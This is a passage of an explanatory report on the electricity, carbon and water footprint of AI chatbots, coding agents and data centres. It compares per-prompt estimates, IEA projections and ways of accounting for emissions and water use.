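To get its median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, Google calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. This is unusual, because a median would normally come from ranking the individual prompts by energy. Google's method counts long and short prompts to the same model as equal, and the result can jump when the middle prompt moves from one model to another.

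Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that it used about 8 Wh in 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. The improvements they list include smaller models that learn from larger ones, so part of the fall may have come from moving ordinary traffic to a small model. Prompts moved this way would use less energy, but energy per prompt may have fallen much less for someone who kept using Google's largest model.

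### Why older estimates said 3 watt-hours

The claim that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search, comes from a 2023 article by the researcher Alex de Vries and is based on estimates rather than metered queries. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, which would use 564,000 kWh a day. Dividing this by an estimated 195 million daily requests gives 2.9 Wh per request.

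Epoch AI traced most of the excess to the assumed workload. SemiAnalysis had assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) of output for each request. Real chatbot answers averaged under 300 tokens in one large collection of conversations. The older estimate also assumed less efficient chips, a model with more active parameters, and servers running at full power all the time.

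Epoch AI's replacement builds up from the computation:

1. Generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. Assuming 100 billion active parameters and a generous 500 tokens of output, an answer takes 100 trillion operations.
2. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, but chips answering requests may achieve only a tenth of that, so the answer takes about one second of a chip's time.
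3. With its share of the server and building, the chip could draw up to 1,500 watts, and it probably averages 70 per cent of that. One second at 1,050 watts comes to 0.29 Wh.

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4o's size, and Epoch AI says other reasonable assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Four months after Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025), close to Epoch AI's central figure. The match is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Altman did not say how he calculated his figure or what it included.

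Some newer estimates look higher because they include more of the energy used. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, estimates 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

### What the published estimates add up to

TokWatt, which Bahi began compiling in late October 2026, contains 134 estimates from 13 sources. Each entry records the functional unit and which parts of the system the source counted. Bahi adjusts the estimates to a common boundary of server plus building overhead. Bahi multiplies figures that cover only the AI chips by 1.72, the ratio of Google's total to its chips-only component, and figures that cover the whole server but not the building by 1.13, a typical PUE. Only 22 estimates needed either adjustment.

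A single factor cannot fit all hardware. Luo and colleagues' server used 1.7 to 1.8 times as much energy as its AI chips, so including the building's energy use would bring the multiplier to around 2. Bahi tested a factor of 2, which did not change the values for short answers, reasoning answers or agent tasks because the median estimate for each already had the wider boundary. No adjustment can correct for batching. Multiplying Google's 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well short of 0.24 Wh, because the narrow figure came from unusually efficient sites.

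The table gives TokWatt's reference values, each the median of the estimates that Bahi judged most relevant.

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
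| One task given to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

The first row has the best support. Five estimates for mainstream chatbots, by different groups using different methods, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. They include Google's measurement, Altman's statement and the calculations by Epoch AI and Microsoft. It seems safe to say that an ordinary text question in 2025 used a few tenths of a watt-hour.

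The reasoning figure is much weaker than its ten estimates suggest, because nine come from one study by Jegham and colleagues. They inferred energy use from the speed of commercial services and assumptions about the hardware, so an error in those assumptions would affect all nine. The tenth estimate, from Oviedo and colleagues, is 3.91 Wh for an answer of about 5,000 tokens. That is 13 times their figure for an ordinary query, mainly because a reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps. Luo and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. Turning on a model's extended reasoning barely changed the energy per token, but the model produced 75 per cent more tokens on hard mathematics problems and 21 per cent more on easier ones.

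The 150 Wh for an agent task comes from one person's records.

### Why agents use so much more

In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink in August 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. The model wrote about 0.4 per cent of those tokens, and 96 per cent were material it had already processed in an earlier call.

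This happens because a language model retains nothing between calls. Each time an agent opens a file or runs a test, the software sends the model the whole history of the session again, with the new result at the end. To avoid repeating all the work, the service stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a cache. But the chip must still read these results from memory for every new token it generates, and the number of results grows as the session goes on.

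*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy that AI agents' requests use, with a formula derived from the operations a model performs and fitted to measurements of 13 open models. An agent makes many calls to a model, and by this formula a typical one takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary request. Caching removes 93 per cent of the energy needed to process the input, but the call still takes 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary request, mostly because of reads from memory.

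Hausfather's logs contain exact token counts, but estimating electricity use from them requires assumptions, since Anthropic publishes no energy figures. AI companies charge about a tenth as much for a cached token as for a fresh one, so Hausfather assumed that a cached token also uses a tenth of the energy, and tried 1 and 25 per cent as limits. Three published conversion methods gave between 70 and 330 kWh for the eight weeks, and the figure of 150 Wh per prompt comes from the best estimate of 170 kWh. Counting the same prompts at the rate for a chatbot question would have given 0.3 kWh, which is hundreds of times too low.

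Couch, a software developer, had done a similar calculation in January, which put the median session at 41 Wh and the median working day at 1,300 Wh. Couch started from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a question with a very long document and used Anthropic's prices to divide that energy between input and output. This gave 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens, 1,950 Wh per million output tokens and 39 Wh per million cached tokens. Couch calls this "napkin math", and prices reflect business strategy as well as cost.

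Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh of electricity, 15 times as much as Couch's, mostly because it processed around 17 times as many tokens. Their estimates of energy per token agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because one of Hausfather's three methods used Couch's conversion factors.

A third set of logs suggests that the main uncertainty is in converting tokens to electricity. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) covers ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which used 0.99 billion tokens, 94.8 per cent of them cache reads. The paper applies two estimation methods to the same records: EcoLogits, a widely used calculator that leaves out input tokens, and its own method, which includes the electricity used to read the cache. Dividing each estimate by the number of tokens it covers makes the three sets of logs comparable.

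| Records | Tokens | Estimated electricity | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, EcoLogits | 0.99 billion | 10 kWh | 10 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, own method | 0.99 billion | 250 kWh | 250 |

Nobody has checked either of the last two methods against a meter for such long sessions. A method that ignores input must underestimate electricity use when input is almost everything the model processes. Vartziotis and colleagues, however, accept that their result is at or towards the high end of what is plausible. They calibrated their method on requests of about 1,000 tokens and applied it to sessions over a hundred times longer. If their figure were right, Hausfather's eight weeks would have used about 800 kWh, more than twice the top of the published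 range.

Even the token counts can be wrong. Claude Code's logs repeat the same usage record on several lines, and Hausfather found that adding them all up more than doubles the total. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the logs can also undercount. When the main agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, its log records only the helper's last call, which understates the helper's tokens tenfold. Correcting this raised their estimate of total energy by only 5 per cent, because the helpers did little of the work and mostly ran on a small model.

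Their analysis also suggests that starting a new session for each task would have cut the estimated energy by up to 60 per cent, because the agent would no longer carry the history of earlier, unrelated tasks. The saving would be smaller if the agent had to look up some of that information again.

### Agents on a metered server

Luo and colleagues avoided the conversion problem by running an agent on their own server. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to attempt 50 software-repair tasks from a standard benchmark. The average task took 2,989 kilojoules, or about 830 Wh. That is more than five times TokWatt's figure for an agent task, although Qwen3.8-27B is probably much smaller than the models Hausfather used.

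The agent used so much energy mainly because the server handled one request at a time. Per token of output, it used 63 times as much energy as the same server did when busy with ordinary chat requests. The mathematics tests also ran one at a time, but without tools or a long history, and they used about 32 times as much energy per token as the busy server. So handling requests one at a time rather than in batches seems to account for a factor of roughly 32, and features specific to agents for a further factor of two. One of those features is that the AI chips were almost idle while the agent ran a test or searched files, but the rest of the server kept drawing power.

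A commercial service can fill those gaps with other customers' requests. If this recovered the whole factor of 32, the same task would take about 26 Wh, but that is probably too optimistic because long sessions use a lot of memory and leave less room for batching. The experiment therefore leaves a wide range of estimates for a commercial agent's electricity use, and only a provider's own measurements, like those Google made for text prompts, could narrow it much.

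Using several agents on a task usually takes more energy than using one. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared different arrangements of agents on several software tasks and machines. Energy use generally rose with the complexity of the arrangement, with exceptions in code generation, log analysis and detecting security flaws.

### Counting the attempts that fail

An agent may fail repeatedly before it produces anything useful, so a per-call figure doesn't show how much energy a useful result takes. Panigrahy and colleagues describe a reasoning problem that a small model solved on its third attempt. The three attempts used 487 joules over 21 calls (3,600 joules make one watt-hour), an average of 23 joules per call. Counting only the successful attempt gives 159 joules, about a third of the total.

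One proposed measure is energy per correct result, which divides all the energy used, including on failed attempts, by the number of correct results. It can also help show when an agent is worth using. An agent that takes ten times the energy of a single model call can use less energy per correct result only if the single call fails more than 90 per cent of the time.

The tests covered 11,621 problems and mostly used small models. Where a single call already succeeded fairly often, the agent always used more energy per correct answer, from 1.84 to 51 times as much. The agent did better on an exact calculation that the models usually got wrong by themselves, because it could use a calculator. With Mistral 7B, a single call solved 3 of 30 problems, and the agent used only 4 per cent as much energy per correct answer.

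Measuring energy per correct answer instead of per problem can change which model looks most efficient. In 6 of 14 comparisons, the model that used the least energy per problem was not the one that used the least per correct answer. TinyLlama, which has about a billion parameters, used little electricity per problem but was wrong so often that a model with 30 billion parameters used less per correct answer.

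## Adding single uses up to national demand and emissions

Grid operators plan in watts, the rate at which people use electricity, so they have to convert a figure in watt-hours per task. If *N* people each use *E* watt-hours a day, their average draw in watts is:

*P* = *N* × *E* / 24

Bahi's rule of thumb is that every 24 Wh each person uses per day, across a billion people, adds up to an average draw of one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

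If a billion people each asked a chatbot ten short questions a day, at 0.34 Wh per answer, they would draw an average of about 0.14 GW. If 50 million software developers used coding agents all day, at 2,150 Wh each, they would draw about 4.5 GW, roughly 32 times as much with a twentieth as many people.

The developer figure is far less certain, because it comes from two people's logs. Their range of 1,200 to 5,900 Wh gives 2.5 to 12.3 GW. The calculation also assumes that developers work every day of the year. At 230 working days a year, the low end of the range averages 1.6 GW, which is still 11 times the chatbot total.

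Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question can reasonably ignore the electricity it will use, but that small amount is a poor guide to AI's total demand. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's latest report on the subject, calculate that 10 billion queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, less than 1 per cent of data centres' electricity use. The companies that publish per-query figures have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between training, video, agents and other work.

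### How much of the total is AI

Spencer and Singh estimate that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5 per cent of all electricity and an average draw of 55 GW. The United States accounted for 224 TWh, China for 117 and Europe for 72.

No one meters this total. The IEA starts from shipments of servers and estimates the average power of each type:

server power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

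A server that draws 2 kW when idle and 10 kW at full load averages 6 kW at half utilisation. Multiplying by 1.38, the world average power usage effectiveness (PUE) in 2025, adds cooling and other overhead and brings this to 8.3 kW. The result depends on how busy servers are assumed to be, and other forecasters get different totals. Bahi cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that puts data centre electricity use in 2025 at 447 TWh.

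Data centre electricity demand grew by 17 per cent in 2025, while overall electricity demand grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Spencer and Singh project that all data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand. AI-focused sites would use 465 TWh of that, more than three times their 2025 use, which implies that they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025. If so, their 50 per cent growth that year accounted for about 50 of the 70 TWh that data centres added.

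"AI-focused" sites are those with large numbers of servers containing specialised AI chips, whatever the chips are used for. Some are used to recommend videos or model proteins, and Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies don't use much of the world's AI computing capacity. But the category misses AI that runs in ordinary data centres. The IEA's totals also leave out the networks that carry data to users, and AI that runs on phones, cars and robots.

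Chip sales provide a rough check on the 150 TWh implied by the IEA's figures, which is an average of 17 GW. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for the rest of the server, networking and cooling. Running them all at full power would take about 30 GW. Spencer and Singh estimate that data centres use 48 per cent of their capacity on average, which would make the actual draw 14 GW. That is compatible with the IEA's 17 GW, though AI chips may run closer to capacity than the average data centre, and some of those sold were probably not yet running.

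### Bottlenecks and finance

The 2030 projection assumes that growth at AI-focused sites slows from 50 per cent in 2025 to an average of about 25 per cent a year. Spencer and Singh expect this mainly because builders can't get equipment and connections fast enough. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five, while a grid connection can take five to ten years. A shortage of memory for AI chips could last until at least late 2027, and current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year.

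| IEA case | Main assumption | TWh in 2030 | TWh in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment, local delays | 833 | 942 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as the base case, but more efficient models | 868 | 1,013 |
| Base | Current trends and bottlenecks | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Stronger adoption, and suppliers clear the bottlenecks | 1,008 | 1,637 |

The cases differ by 175 TWh in 2030 and by almost 700 TWh in 2035. Lists of planned projects do little to narrow that range. By January 2026, large users, mostly data centres, had asked the Texas grid operator for over 230 GW of connections. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW, and developers will probably never build many of these projects.

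Money could also run short. The base case requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five large technology companies are on course to be investing more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. Construction could therefore slow if lenders lost confidence in AI's profits. Epoch AI doesn't expect this soon, however, and concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

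Recent chip data, however, suggest faster growth than the IEA's base case. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chips do about 30 to 40 per cent more work per watt each year, so the power needed by each quarter's new chips has been growing by 80 or 90 per cent a year. In the base case, the number of AI chips shipped grows by only about 17 per cent a year to 2030. The two rates aren't directly comparable because newer chips draw more power, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If suppliers overcome the memory shortage early, the 2030 projection will probably be too low.

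If the recent trend continues, American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade, according to Ostrovsky. The IEA's base case projects the same capacity for all American data centres.

### Why efficiency has not lowered the total

Total electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. The IEA reports a tenfold yearly fall in energy per task. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50 per cent in 2025, so if that fall had applied to all their work, the number of tasks would have grown 15-fold. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the electricity goes to training and not every service becomes more efficient at the same rate.

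The number of users at the major AI providers roughly tripled in a year, and each person's energy use can also rise despite efficiency gains if they switch to harder tasks. For example, someone might ask ten short questions a day, using 3.4 Wh in total, and a year later give an agent one task a day instead. At the earlier efficiency, that task would take 150 Wh. After a tenfold improvement, it would still take 15 Wh, more than four times what the questions used.

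Hardware and software for agents are improving especially quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This could save electricity, depending on how much extra work people give to agents.

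#### Telling a rebound from ordinary growth

A rebound effect is the extra use that an efficiency improvement causes, usually by making something cheaper. Economists express it as the share of the expected saving that this extra use cancels. A rebound above 100 per cent means the improvement increased total consumption, a result known as Jevons' paradox.

Suppose a service uses 100 GWh a year. Its engineers halve the energy per task, the number of tasks grows to 2.4 times its old level, and consumption rises to 120 GWh. This looks like Jevons' paradox, but the answer depends on how many tasks people would have run anyway:

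- If the number of tasks would have stayed the same, the service would have used 100 GWh without the improvement. The expected saving was 50 GWh, but consumption rose by 20 GWh, so the rebound is 140 per cent.
- If the number of tasks would have grown to 1.8 times its old level, the service would have used 180 GWh. The expected saving was 90 GWh and the actual saving was 60 GWh, so the rebound is 33 per cent.

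Spencer and Singh attribute some of AI's growth to Jevons' paradox. Their evidence is that efficiency and use have risen together, but models also became more capable over the same period, and people might have used better models more even at the old price.

Better evidence would come from a fall in cost unrelated to quality or demand. For example, a provider could cut the price of an unchanged model for randomly chosen customers and record how much more they used it. Researchers would also need to know how much of an energy saving providers pass on to customers. Most of a data centre's costs are for hardware and a small share is for electricity, so a chip that only uses less power may barely change what customers pay, whereas software that needs half as many chips could change it a lot. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra for another question, so any rebound among them would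 have to come through higher usage limits or better features.

### Turning electricity into emissions

A company with 1,000 developers who each use 2,150 Wh a day, 230 days a year, needs about 500 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year. The resulting carbon emissions depend on the accounting method. Average accounting multiplies the electricity used by the grid's average emissions per MWh. Marginal accounting counts the emissions that would disappear if the company stopped using the electricity, so the result depends on which power station would then produce less. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, regardless of where its supply physically comes from.

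The table assumes a grid that averages 350 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh, where a gas plant emitting 450 kg per MWh adjusts its output as demand changes. The company buys 500 MWh of solar power a year, but the panels generate only 300 MWh of that when the company needs electricity.

| Method | Calculation | Tonnes of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 500 MWh × 350 kg | 175 |
| Marginal | 500 MWh × 450 kg | 225 |
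| Market-based, matched over the year | 0 MWh × 350 kg | 0 |
| Market-based, matched hour by hour | 200 MWh × 350 kg | 70 |

Average accounting suits a national inventory because the shares of all users add up to the grid's total. Marginal accounting is the right choice for deciding whether or where to run a workload, but marginal emissions are harder to estimate. The plant that responds to extra demand changes from hour to hour, and over several years a large new data centre may cause someone to build a power station. The marginal figure could double if the responding plant burned coal, or be close to zero if the grid had wind power going to waste.

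A market-based figure of zero may reflect a real reduction in emissions or only a transfer of credit. Spencer and Singh describe two nuclear contracts that illustrate the difference. Microsoft's agreement to buy power from Three Mile Island supports the restart of a closed reactor, which would add low-carbon electricity. Amazon's agreement is with the Susquehanna plant, which was already running. Unless the plant would otherwise have closed, Amazon's purchase mostly leaves other customers with dirtier electricity. Google and Microsoft aim to match their consumption hour by hour by 2030, which would make their claims more accurate but wouldn't show whether the contracts added any generation.

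Shares of "renewable" energy are also an imprecise guide to emissions. Ostrovsky reports that about 65 per cent of data centres' energy is nonrenewable, compared with 57 per cent for the American grid. But nuclear power counts as nonrenewable and emits almost no carbon when running, so the difference in emissions could be larger or smaller than the eight-point difference in nonrenewable energy.

### Projected emissions and promised savings

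The IEA projects that data centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 per cent of global power sector emissions. A year earlier it had projected 300 million tonnes, according to AFP's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). AFP put global carbon dioxide emissions from all sources at 41.6 billion tonnes in 2024, so 350 million tonnes would be a little under 1 per cent of that.

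The IEA also estimates that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) of energy in 2035, about 3 per cent of global final energy consumption. In its base case, data centres would use 4.3 EJ of electricity that year. If all the saved energy would have come from natural gas, which emits about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per EJ, the savings would avoid roughly 760 million tonnes. AI applications would then need to achieve 46 per cent of these savings to offset data centres' emissions. The required share would be lower if the savings displaced coal and higher if they reduced electricity use on a clean grid.

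Achieving even 46 per cent looks doubtful. Spencer and Singh got the 13.5 EJ by scaling up case studies to whole sectors, and they say most successes so far have been individual projects. Energy companies lack staff with digital skills, and much of their equipment isn't connected to systems that could collect data. Some of the showcase projects don't measure energy savings. One AI system provides 2 GW of flexible demand across 250,000 European buildings, which helps the grid at busy times but may only move consumption to another hour. The evidence that American utilities have reduced outages with AI comes from C3.ai, which sells such software.

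Reflecting this difference in quality, the IEA includes data centre demand in the scenarios of its *World Energy Outlook*, its main long-term forecast, but leaves out the savings. It also leaves out the extra buying and travel that would follow if AI made economies grow faster, which Spencer and Singh estimate could add 6 to 19 EJ to energy demand in 2035. They warn against combining these figures into one net effect because some are much more speculative than others. Still, the low estimate would offset nearly half the potential savings, and the high one would exceed them.

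Even if the savings are real, they may not depend on generative AI. Many of the tools that adjust a building's heating or a furnace's fuel use are small, specialised models that need far less computing than a chatbot. Generative AI has contributed some techniques to these tools, and may speed up research into batteries and other materials. But factories and building managers could save much of the 13.5 EJ without further growth in chatbots and agents, so the savings are a weak argument for accepting the emissions from that growth.

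## Measuring water use and its effect on a community

A data centre's water use depends largely on how it gets rid of heat, so two sites with identical computers can have very different effects on the local water supply.

### Following the heat out of the building

In a typical large data centre, heat passes through three loops of fluid, as Masanet (2026) explains in *Estimating data center water use*, a review of research on the subject:

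1. Air or liquid flows past the chips, warms up and carries their heat to a heat exchanger. If the coolant is a liquid, it circulates in sealed pipes.
2. Chilled water picks up the heat at the exchanger and takes it to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that cools the water for another round.
3. A separate supply of water carries the heat from the chiller to a cooling tower outdoors. The tower sprays the warm water downwards while air flows up through it. Some of the water evaporates, taking heat with it, and the rest returns to the chiller.

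Most of the water consumption happens in the cooling tower. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the tower's water and replace it. This increases withdrawal, but the drained water usually goes to a sewage works and isn't consumed.

A company that advertises "closed-loop" cooling may mean only the pipes around the servers, which need little water after the first filling. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop at a site with 100 megawatts of computers takes roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, about as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. But the outdoor loop that carries the heat away may evaporate water all summer. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, will recirculate the same water around its servers but still need up to 8 million gallons (30 million litres) a day when complete, according to Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues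 (2026) in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. Even a closed outdoor loop can consume water, because some towers spray water over the outside of sealed coils.

### What dry cooling costs in electricity

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air across sealed coils of fluid, and no water evaporates. Unlike evaporative cooling, it can't cool the fluid below the temperature of the outdoor air, so on hot days the site may have to run its chillers harder, when air conditioning is already straining the grid.

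*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of American public water systems, cites technology companies' statements that evaporative cooling uses 25 to 35 per cent less electricity than dry cooling, especially in summer. The difference is smaller over a whole year. Of two Nevada sites with the same owner, the one that relied mainly on dry cooling had a power usage effectiveness (PUE) 6 to 10 per cent higher. Dry cooling may also shift some water use to the power stations that generate the extra electricity.

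The trade-off may be much weaker for new AI servers, which can run on warm coolant. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) simulated liquid-cooled servers in 57 cities. With coolant entering the racks at 49°C, dry coolers could work without chillers for at least 99.5 per cent of the year in every climate zone. Evaporative systems could do the same with coolant at 33°C. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, though the medians were close, at 1.075 and 1.083. Its PUE was lower partly because the model kept the evaporative systems' spray pumps running all the time.

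Warmer coolant makes chips run hotter and draw more power, an increase that PUE doesn't show. In San Francisco, the simulated evaporative system used the least energy overall with coolant at only 21°C. Han and colleagues also note that air still removes a fifth or more of the heat in liquid-cooled AI racks. A claim that dry cooling needs a third more electricity may therefore be true of an older site on a hot afternoon but not of a new one designed for warm coolant.

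### Water withdrawn and water consumed

Operators usually report water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a site uses per kWh of electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Han and colleagues found 2024 values from 0.06 to 1.36 among 12 large companies' American data centres. At 0.55, the average for the biggest technology companies, a site with a steady computing load of 100 megawatts would consume about 1.3 million litres a day.

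The international standard defines WUE in more than one way. One version counts all the water a site takes in, while another subtracts some of the water that leaves. Masanet reviewed 31 studies of data centre water use, and none specified which version its values followed.

The distinction between withdrawal and consumption matters because data centres return so little of the water they withdraw. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiles records for 65 facilities. The median facility withdrew 121,000 US gallons a day (a gallon is about 3.8 litres), and the largest withdrew 3.9 million. A typical facility consumed 74 per cent of what it withdrew, compared with an average of about 12 per cent for American public water supplies, since homes return most of their water through the sewers. People can therefore make the problem look small or large by choosing which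 figure to quote. Around Washington, DC, according to Akinade and colleagues, data centres account for 1 per cent of withdrawals, but 9 per cent of consumption over the year and up to 12 per cent in summer.

### Why estimates for one answer range from 0.26 to 50 millilitres

A data centre's direct water use happens on site, mostly for cooling. Its indirect use includes the water that power stations consume to generate its electricity and the water that factories use to make its chips. Cooley and Shimabuku report that indirect consumption is 2.4 to 12 times direct consumption in the available studies. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes a Harvard analysis that falls within that range. It found that 472 large American data centres use about 300 billion litres a year, roughly three quarters of it for generating electricity.

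The best-known figures for a single chatbot answer draw the boundary in different places.

| Estimate | Water per answer | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt (2025) | 0.26 mL | Cooling on site |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 response (2023) | 10–50 mL | Cooling on site and electricity generation |
| Mistral, 400-token answer (2025) | 45 mL | The life cycle, including making the hardware |

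Google's figure follows from its energy measurement. The median prompt used 0.24 Wh, of which about 0.22 Wh went to the computers. At roughly 1.2 litres of water per kWh, the computers' share comes to 0.26 mL. Including power stations means multiplying the full 0.24 Wh by the water the grid consumes per kWh. The American studies in Masanet's review used values from 1.11 to 7.6 litres per kWh, which would add 0.27 to 1.8 mL and bring the total to about 0.5 to 2.1 mL, still well below 10 mL.

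Electricity use explains most of the remaining gap. Li and colleagues assumed that GPT-3 used about 4 Wh to write a page of text, about 17 times as much as Google's median prompt. Multiplying 0.5 to 2.1 mL by 17 gives roughly 9 to 36 mL, which covers much of the older range. So the 2023 estimate was reasonable for an inefficient early model, but it's out of date for an ordinary question today.

Mistral's 45 mL figure is harder to compare because the French AI company did not publish the electricity use behind it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference from Google's figure comes from the wider boundary and how much from the model or the grid. Water for making chips is the least certain part of any life-cycle figure. Han and colleagues and Akinade and colleagues both cite Apple, whose supply chain accounts for over 99 per cent of its water footprint. Apple mainly sells phones and computers,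 so that share is a poor guide for data centres.

### How study design changes a national estimate

The choices that affect a single prompt also affect national totals. Masanet expresses the calculation as:

water = computing electricity × (WUE + PUE × water per kWh of grid electricity)

To show how much the inputs matter, Masanet applied high and low published values to American data centres in 2030. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the formula.

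| Input or result | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity | 295 TWh | 612 TWh |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Water per kWh of grid electricity | 1.11 L | 7.6 L |
| Consumed on site | 0.07 trillion L | 1.5 trillion L |
| Consumed to generate electricity | 0.34 trillion L | 8.1 trillion L |
| Total | 0.4 trillion L | 9.7 trillion L |

The totals differ about 24-fold. Electricity demand accounts for a factor of two, and the assumed water use per kWh accounts for the rest. Each column combines extreme values from different studies, so the totals don't give a range of likely outcomes. Some of the inputs are also much weaker than others. The 7.6-litre figure comes from a projection to 2030 that relied on power station data from 1995 to 2000, passed on through two earlier reports.

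#### Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs

Hydropower causes some of the largest disagreements because analysts have to decide how much of the evaporation from a dam's reservoir to attribute to electricity. A gross figure counts all the evaporation, while a net figure subtracts what the land and river lost before the dam existed. Many reservoirs also supply irrigation water, control floods or attract boaters, so an analyst can attribute the whole loss to electricity or divide it among all the uses.

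In one American dataset, hydropower consumes 84 litres per kWh if electricity bears all of the reservoir's gross water loss, but only 4.32 if all the reservoir's uses share the net loss equally. Under the first method, even a little hydropower can dominate a grid's average. If a grid gets a tenth of its electricity from dams and the rest from sources that consume 1.5 litres per kWh, its average is 9.8 litres per kWh by the first method and 1.8 by the second. Masanet found that 85 per cent of the studies that included water for electricity neither mentioned nor explained this choice.

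The higher figure is a particularly poor estimate of the water use a new data centre adds, because an existing reservoir loses about the same amount of water whether or not another customer connects to the grid.

#### The comparison with Sub-Saharan Africa

A June 2026 comparison from the United Nations University's water institute depends heavily on this kind of accounting. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) projects that generating electricity for the world's data centres in 2030 will have a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres, and equates this with the minimum domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa for a year.

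The division is correct, but it allows each person only about 20 litres a day. Americans use about 310 litres a day at home, so the same volume would supply around 82 million of them. The total also covers every kind of data centre. The press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), describes them as "powering artificial intelligence", but Aczel and colleagues expect AI to account for 40 per cent of their electricity use. If AI's share of the water is the same, it would be about 3.7 trillion litres.

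The bigger problem is the water factor. Dividing 9.3 trillion litres by the projected 945 TWh gives 9.8 litres per kWh, more than the highest American value in Masanet's review. Masanet's ranges for fuel-burning and other non-hydro power plants stay below 5 litres per kWh, so a world average near 10 almost certainly includes a lot of evaporation from reservoirs or water for growing energy crops. With the lowest American factor, 1.11, the same electricity would consume about 1 trillion litres, enough for roughly 140 million people at 20 litres a day. Neither American value is right for the whole world, but the headline figure depends heavily on which factor is used.

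The 9.3 trillion litres also leaves out cooling at the data centres themselves, the use most likely to compete with households for treated water. Water that evaporates behind a Brazilian dam was never available to a family in Niger. The comparison gives a sense of volume, but it doesn't show that data centres deprive anyone in Africa of water. Aczel and colleagues make a stronger case that low-carbon electricity can still need a lot of water. By their estimate, replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by 72 per cent on average but raises the water footprint more than 30-fold.

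### Whether the utility can supply the hottest day

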